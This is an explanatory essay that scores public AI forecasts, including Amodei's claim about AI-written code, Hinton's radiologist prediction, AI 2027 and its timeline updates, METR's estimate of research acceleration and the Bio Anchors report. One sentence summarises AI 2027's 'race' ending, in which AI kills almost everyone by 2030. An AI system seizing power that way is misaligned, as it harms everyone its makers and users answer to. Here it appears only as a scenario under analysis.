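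Both remarks appear in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), which assesses the prediction. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, applied the prediction only to Anthropic, a reading it considered charitable. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged, meaning added to code that colleagues might use. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers can't check it.

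Early in 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that his prediction had come true at Anthropic. He called it "a very weak criterion" and said people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about code. He also said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, when at least ten months had passed. Readers who counted from his date would place the deadline later than it was.

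Other people at Anthropic gave different figures. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, quotes Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, and a more cautious spokesperson. Anthropic later published its own figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Share written by AI | Code counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
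| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | Anthropic and some other companies, then "many teams" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged lines at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Code across Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code at Anthropic |

Redwood Research conceded that AI's share of code depends on what counts as code. It thought the share in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if everything useful counts, including scripts that run once. It argued that most listeners would have thought of merged code, which is reasonable because people usually measure a programmer's output that way. But Amodei had not ruled out the broader definition.

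Redwood expected the AI-written share of merged code to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic reported "more than 80%" 14 months after the prediction. It would probably have said so if its share had passed 90%, so Redwood's range may also have been slightly too early.

### What one bit of credit means

Redwood also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. Someone who predicts that something will happen in "three to six months" presumably thinks it is about as likely to take less than four and a half months as more. Redwood took this to imply a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss.

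One way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened. Each doubling is worth one bit. A rival who had given failure a 70% chance would beat Amodei by

log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1 bit,

and a rival who had given it 90% would beat him by about 1.4 bits. Redwood put its own lead at a little over one bit. If someone had trusted the two equally beforehand, they should now give Redwood about twice as much weight as Amodei on questions like this one.

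That is a modest penalty, as it should be for a single forecast. The probabilities on both sides of the comparison are also reconstructions. Amodei never said 65%, and Redwood's author had predicted a miss without giving probabilities, so he guessed afterwards what they would have been. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that people tend to make such guesses in their own favour.

### Whether Amodei changed the claim

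In September 2025 Amodei complained that people considered his prediction false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. The complaint was fair on this point, because he had said in the original interview that programmers would still be needed.

But he had not limited the prediction to Anthropic. If AI had been writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025, he would surely have claimed success. The press also read the prediction broadly. Business Insider reported that AI could be writing all the code "in our software" within a year, according to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). On that reading, the prediction failed badly. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of his company's code, and a January 2026 study in Science found that it wrote about 29% of the Python functions American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.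 Neither figure is for September 2025, but both are so far below 90% that the difference in dates matters little.

The prediction therefore came true late at Anthropic and was wrong about software in general. Amodei changed it by answering a question about all code with figures for his own company. Redwood thought a careful reader of Amodei's remarks to Benioff could still get roughly the right picture, but that Amodei hadn't clearly corrected "absolutely true", and journalists understandably repeated it.

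He was right that the criterion is weak. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, then adds an AI that writes 900 more. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the people write as much as before. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. The company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote 80% of the larger amount, people wrote the other 20%, or 1.6 times as much as before (8 × 0.2). Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for people to be writing less than they did in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026).

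But Amodei called the criterion weak only after claiming to have met it. He then gave Patel harder ones: AI writing all the code, doing 90% and then all of a software engineer's present tasks, and cutting demand for engineers by 90%. Anyone checking his forecasts can now ask which of these he means. In January 2026, for example, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, a forecast about tasks that can't be checked by counting lines of code.

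### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his best-known prediction onstage in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, would outperform radiologists. The New Republic (2024) quotes him as then adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

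The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about what AI could do, but his advice depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans hospitals would want, which he knew much less about.

The five-year date passed in 2021, and the ten-year hedge expires in late 2026. AI has become good at parts of the job, but most of the models Gans describes detect one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover a day's work. A radiologist quoted in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* points out that even a model more reliable than a person on average will make some mistakes a person would not.

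The advice has held up less well than the prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that there is still a shortage. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025).

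In 2023, according to The New Republic, Hinton gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. That moved his predicted range from 2021–2026 to 2033–2038, which is 12 years later, although only seven years had passed since his 2016 prediction. Repeating the old forecast out of habit would have moved the range by only seven years, so the larger shift suggests he had concluded that the problem was harder than he first thought.

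In 2025 Hinton commented on the prediction to the New York Times, and other outlets summarised his answer differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he clarified he had been speaking purely about image analysis, which implies that his listeners misunderstood him. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thought the direction was right but admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected progress too soon, which implies that he misjudged the job.

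Hinton's clarification is only partly fair. His 2016 argument was about images, and Gans understood it that way. But the advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is nearly all they do. Hinton also compared radiologists themselves to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He would surely have taken credit if hospitals had stopped needing them. Some people also acted on the broader reading. The doctor training in radiology who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Even the narrower prediction about images did not come true within the five years Hinton gave it.

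### Two errors of substance

Hinton gave a more useful account in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. Without softening his prediction, he said he had claimed that radiologists would no longer read scans in about five years, and he called it a bad prediction. One reason he gave was that demand for scans is elastic, so hospitals do more of them when AI makes them cheaper to read. The other was that he had known too little about radiologists. He had based his idea of them on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had taken a job only interpreting scans.

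Other forecasters can use these reasons as things to check before predicting that AI will eliminate a job. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI took over all of it and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would still need two-thirds of their radiologists. If the number of scans then rose by half, and the rest of the work rose with it, they would need as many as before (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). Anyone could have done this calculation in 2016 after asking radiologists how they spent their day. The defence "I only meant image analysis" gives other forecasters nothing to check, because it treats the prediction as sound and doesn't explain why it failed.

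Hinton's second reason has better support than his first. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, but the population was ageing and more people had health insurance. The New Republic article describes a workplace with only one rudimentary AI package in 2024. If that was typical, cheaper reading by AI can't explain much of the earlier growth. Hinton's two reasons also leave out insurance payment rules. The main American public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, which protects radiologists' jobs however good the software is.

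He still described himself as "way early", and expects AI to do nearly all scan reading eventually. That part of the prediction may come true later than he said, but he gave no new date, so nobody can check it. He also played down the occasion, saying it was "just a lecture at a hospital" and that he hadn't thought of it as a public statement, although it was a conference talk that someone filmed.

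In the same interview, Hinton applied the lesson about elasticity to call centres. He argued that people won't make many more calls about their bills just because answering them is cheap, so AI will replace everyone who answers them. The interviewer objected that companies that let AI handle simple requests now have their staff spend longer on difficult calls, because those calls are valuable to the business. If so, Hinton may be repeating his second error, which was to assume that he knew what a job consists of.

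### Altman on jobs

At a bank's conference in Sydney in May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and his executives had been "roughly right" on the technological predictions they made when they launched ChatGPT in 2022, and "pretty wrong" on the social and economic implications (Business Standard, *AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse', says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by the time he spoke, and was "delighted to be wrong".

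He said specifically what he had expected and admitted that it didn't happen, which is more than many forecasters do. But the same report doesn't list the technological predictions he was grading, so readers can't check his grade of "roughly right" against them. He also had reasons to like this verdict, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably be glad to hear that its technology works and won't cause mass unemployment.

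His explanations are harder to assess, because they have different implications. In Sydney he said that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer some of his messages, then gone back to answering some himself. If this preference is the main reason, his prediction about jobs was wrong in substance, and AI may never replace many of them. CTech reports that in August he told the podcaster David Senra that disruption had been slower than he expected after GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies. Inertia only delays change, so on this account his prediction was just early. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* adds that he thought the whole industry had been too ambitious about timelines.

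Both explanations could be partly true, since Altman was talking about jobs in May and mainly about software businesses in August. But a young person choosing a career needs to know which one applies to office work. Altman gave no date by which inertia should have worn off, and he said the risk to jobs "still may" materialise.

### Sceptics overtaken

Sceptics' expectations can also be checked. The blogger behind the technology site Daring Fireball set a calendar reminder to revisit Amodei's claim after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In March 2026, he wrote that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new code, much of it for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. He had not published his doubts as a forecast, so he could easily have said nothing. However, he gave no figures to support the 90%, and may have conceded too much.

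In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a machine trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said that no text explains this, and that even a machine as powerful as a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Within two years, ordinary chatbots could answer questions about such situations.

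LeCun's "never" had no due date, but a single success would refute it, so he could not say that only his timing was wrong. He might have argued that his own interview had put the answer into the training data. That may be true of his exact example, but chatbots can also handle versions with other objects and furniture. He could also have argued that a chatbot can give the right answer without understanding it, but he had said the machine would not learn the fact, and he would have counted wrong answers as evidence for his prediction.

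When he returned to the podcast in March 2024, he argued more generally that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence, because by his estimate a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He already held this broader view in 2022, so he did not invent it as an excuse, and it may still be right. But he had chosen the table himself as an example of what text could not teach, and the failure of that example should have made him somewhat less confident about the limits of text.

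Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, published an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. The share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, a deep-learning system, rose from the low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Marcus can point to a narrower meaning in the essay itself, which said that larger models were not improving enough on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so he passes the test of having documented the narrow version early. Language models do still state falsehoods with confidence. He does less well on the question of credit. In November 2024, after press reports that new models were improving more slowly than their makers had hoped, he published a post headlined "CONFIRMED", announcing that language models had reached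 a point of diminishing returns. The essay had suggested in early 2022, before GPT-4 existed, that this point might already be close.

In 2025 Marcus added that newer systems vindicated him because they combine neural networks with conventional software, such as tools for running code. This position isn't new either, since he had recommended such hybrids in 2022. The newer systems support his view of how AI should be built more than they support his title, because the companies got past whatever obstacle he had in mind without giving up deep learning.

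Douglas Hofstadter's record is closer to Hinton's account of 2026. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat everyone at chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he identified the assumption that had failed, telling the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought." In a 2023 interview, he said that the abilities of language models were making some of his core beliefs collapse. That answers a possible objection that he downgraded chess as soon as a machine became good at it and would do the same with any other skill.

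Marcus has since offered a bet that is easier to test than an essay title. In 2022 he proposed to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on whether AI would reach human-level general intelligence by the end of 2029. He listed five tasks, and a machine would have to manage at least three. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Musk did not take the bet, but the list and the deadline are still on record.

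## Published scenarios and models: AI 2027 and the biological anchors report

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, makes far more dated claims than Marcus's proposed bet, which lists five tasks and one deadline. It is a story about how AI might develop from that year on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which produced it. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems. During 2027, AI goes from doing all the programming to being superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, AI has killed almost everyone by 2030.

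Readers can fairly score AI 2027 against what happens. It is a scenario, which Kokotajlo and colleagues called "one of many possible futures", but they also called it their "best guess", wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and said concrete predictions would let people "evaluate years later who was right".

In its introduction, AI 2027 also cites a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo. It acknowledges that he "got many things wrong" but gives four examples of what he got right, including limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, and none of what he got wrong. These examples are a small, filtered record of his predictions, although the page links to a fuller assessment.

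### The most likely year and the median

On 22 November 2025 the group added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode and the median can differ by years, as in this invented forecast.

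| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, the most likely year, but the median is 2029. The median is usually later than the most likely year in forecasts of inventions, because an invention can be decades late but can't arrive before today.

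The note came more than seven months after publication, but the longer medians weren't new. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it readable, announced the scenario in a blog post the day it appeared. He said in the post that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 and that others on the team had later medians. The note is a fair clarification because the team had documented the narrower meaning well before the outcome.

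The group still did much to encourage the broader reading. They put a single year in the title, and most people would take a "best guess" to be the date its author expects. They would surely accept credit if superintelligence arrived in 2027. They would deserve some for thinking that year the most likely, but less than someone who had said it would happen then.

### The delay of January 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and journalists reported that the group had moved its forecast later. Isshiki (一色), who edits the Japanese site Deep Insider, asked why the group had revised the AI 2027 forecast. He described a delay of about four years, with representative dates of May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence.

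The new dates were later, and the group left the old scenario online, so this was updating. But subtracting the 2027 in the title from 2031 overstates the change, because 2027 was a most likely year and 2031 is a median, so part of the gap was there from the start. The model's date was also not everyone's forecast. Kokotajlo's own median for the software milestone that January was late 2029.

### Grading the first year

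*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's claims about 2025 with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Its estimate of the overall pace is about 0.65.

They reached that figure by averaging over categories of prediction. When they averaged over the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose progress was 90% of the expected pace on six predictions about test scores, but 50% on one about revenue and one about computing power. The average of the three categories is (90 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 63%, but the average of the eight predictions is (6 × 90 + 50 + 50) / 8 = 80%. Using categories keeps six similar predictions from dominating the average, though someone has to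 choose the categories.

The choice affects the new dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated from the pace. In the scenario, AI takes over programming about 21 months after publication and becomes superintelligent by about month 33. Dividing those intervals by the pace gives the dates below.

| Pace | AI does all the programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
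| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65% figure, which was the least favorable to their scenario, and published the spreadsheet so that others could average its figures differently. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and the two dates in their model then moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that the pace was about 75% according to later data.

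Some of the predictions were clearly wrong. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The grading is weaker where it depends on the graders' own estimates. One measure was how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can look up. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked it behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They judged most of the descriptive passages correct, including one about programming systems that take instructions through office chat apps such as Slack. They conceded that not many people used the systems that way, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was right. Kurzweil graded his own predictions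 in much the same way.

The grading comes closest to reinterpreting a prediction when it deals with a mistaken graph. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2025, AI 2027 included a curve predicting how this length would grow, but the curve was later found to be drawn wrongly. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model the curve was meant to show. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the score for the prediction, and 1.04 is useful only for judging the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted the error and gave both numbers, whereas giving only 1.04 would have made an inaccurate prediction look accurate.

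### Two updates towards earlier dates

The group next forecast when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published that April, they moved their medians earlier, and they did so again in August.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
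|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both updates kept the earlier numbers visible and gave reasons for the changes. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited new METR data and faster growth in the length of tasks AI could manage. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

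He also made a more subjective change. He had thought that an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at his new rate. Roughly a third of his shift of a year and a half therefore came from lowering the requirement rather than from AI doing more. He is still forecasting the same event, since he did not change the definition of an automated coder, but a reader who disagrees about Opus 4.6 can add the six months back.

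The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added a method that anyone can repeat with a calculator. It starts from how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers now work 2 times faster, that the doubling time is 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. A critic who thinks that employees exaggerate can use a longer doubling time.

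The August forecasts also show how lopsided a real distribution can be. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 50% date is about two and a half years after his 10% date but more than forty years before his 90% date.

In the same update, Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to "clarify" that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Adding a condition after a forecast has failed would be the first of Tetlock's belief-system defences. They added this one before any of the dates had passed, which is much better. But they added it 16 months after the scenario came out, and it could still be used to excuse a later miss.

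### METR's estimate of acceleration

METR staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, they judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

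Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). An AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, the algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, they must work 4 to 9 times as fast (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra settled on about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of this. In an earlier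 METR study, developers sped up by only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

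Even the published part supports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different route described in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Ord allowed for the fact that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. He may be right, but nobody outside can confirm it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tried to check it against public data, but he ended up convinced.

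Anthropic's threshold shows why exact wording matters. The company had written in advance that it would take special precautions once AI doubled the speed of its research. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The sentence was true as written, but METR concluded that the report as a whole understated the acceleration. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

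### The update of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Kokotajlo and his co-authors changed their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. In the scenario, AI research doesn't speed up that much until five months later.

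Less than three months earlier, their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. If the 1.7 figure is right, that was a serious failure. A rival forecaster who had given it a 20% chance would have scored more than two bits better, and their weight relative to the model should rise at least fivefold. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the model was wrong and discussed possible reasons without settling on one.

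They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder, so a reader who sees "2027" in both the August and November updates could miss how far the forecasts moved.

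These are updates in the full sense, since the old forecasts remain and the new ones can turn out wrong. Whether they are good updates depends heavily on the disputed number. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, the figure to explain is about 1.3, which was much less unlikely under the old model. One of the methods behind the new dates also looks fragile. The group kept only the runs of the old model that reached 1.7 by November, and got a median of February 2027 from them. Those runs were unlikely under a model that had just failed, and they may be unusual in other ways too. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

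The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thought many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, since the companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even people who worry about fast AI progress can evidently underestimate its pace.

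In the title of their update, Lifland and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". A new forecast of 2027 isn't evidence that the old one was right, though the title makes it sound as though events have vindicated the scenario. The five-month lead also concerns only how much AI speeds up research, not progress as a whole. In August, they compared a wider set of predictions with reality and estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

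### Whether anything could refute AI 2027

Isshiki wrote that AI 2027 seemed to him close to fortune-telling and was best used as material for a thought experiment. Critics who call it unfalsifiable have a good case. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, the group can say that it was only the most likely year. If companies slow down, the forecast no longer applies. A slowdown is a real possibility, because Anthropic's chief executive called for one in September 2026 and several rivals supported him. If superintelligence comes in 2032, it will fall within everyone's range. The broadest claim, that superhuman AI will matter more over a decade than the Industrial Revolution did, can't be checked until 2035. Kokotajlo has also moved his dates later and then earlier again, so he will probably have published a forecast close to whatever happens.

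That is a fair description of the story alone, but the group also published numbers that could be proved wrong, and some were. This made it possible for Naam to challenge the scenario's forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario or METR's tests imply, and that the gap grew from June to October 2026. He uses little data from Anthropic, which had released less detail, so his finding and METR's could both be true.

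Probabilities make the later forecasts testable too. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. If none exists by then and nobody has slowed AI development, his 90% forecast will have missed. Lifland's forecast is harder to prove wrong, since he left a 10% chance that it will take until after October 2070. Because the dates shift, every forecast in the series should be scored, or the scores averaged over time, so that nobody gets credit just for the one that happened to land closest. Scoring the November forecast will also require someone to specify how large a slowdown would cancel it, preferably before the end of 2027.

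### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "Bio Anchors", was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when someone could afford it. Cotra based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology. One assumed that training takes as much computation as a human brain does, and another that it takes as much as all the animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. For the second estimate, she multiplied the growth in computing power by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which lets a developer get the same result from less computation. Her dates centred on the 2050s.

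Few people now expect it to take so long. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines the report to find out why. It draws on a 2025 review in which John Crox tested the inputs to Tom Davidson's later version of the model against real data. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the observed figure was about 200%. This and smaller errors in the same direction led her to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

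A simplified calculation shows how much one input can matter. Suppose that AI in 2020 needed a trillion (10¹²) times more effective computation, and that effective computation grows at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 2032 |

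Most of the difference comes from the single correction. When Crox put the observed numbers into the full Davidson model, the model's date moved from 2043 to about 2030.

Cotra also wrote down where the 30% came from, which lets readers trace the error further. They could not have done this from her prediction of the 2050s alone. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. That implies efficiency growing by about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the error. The rest came from the study's rate, because the test was easy and algorithms have improved much faster on the hard problems at the frontier.

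Ajeya Cotra had herself identified algorithmic progress as a weakness of the biological anchors report, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, quoted that passage and told readers to trust the results less because of it, though his main objection concerned Moore's law. The forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as many people now expect, but critics could tell from her disclosure which part to check, years before the data came in.

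The post-mortem has limits. The error in the input is well established, but AGI has not arrived, so the claim that the date was twenty years too late rests on other forecasts. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write AI 2027 and has some stake in the idea that a corrected model gives a date of about 2030. He is generous to some of the critics, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether he would be as generous to an opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for earlier dates partly because he expected a new approach to replace the existing one. That has not happened, but Alexander credits him because he had also allowed that deep learning might succeed sooner. Alexander calls Nostalgebraist, another critic, "spiritually correct".

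Marius Hobbhahn, another reviewer, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also said her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project did use ranges, but its model still assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration its own forecasters now infer. Ranges help only if they are wide enough, and both Cotra and the AI Futures Project underestimated the speed of AI research.

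## Tournaments and surveys with questions fixed in advance

The forecasters behind AI 2027 chose their own predictions and graded many of them. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions and the rules for settling them before anyone makes a forecast, and everyone answers the same questions. This makes it much harder for forecasters to say afterwards that they meant something else. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities on which topics.

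### One AI question from start to finish

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of the year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed FrontierMath, later compared the forecasts with the result.

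Such a question has to specify a quantity, a deadline and a source for the figures. The source mattered here because OpenAI had reported a score of about 25% for its model o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was about 18.7%. Someone who expected the score to double would have forecast 50% from the first figure but only 37% from the second.

The organisers record the date of each forecast. Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best score was 2%, and others answered afterwards. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The dates therefore show that forecasters learned from o3 but slightly overreacted to it, which can't be seen from the overall median of 40%.

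At the end of 2025 the organisers settled the question at 40.7%, using Epoch AI's tests. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges did.

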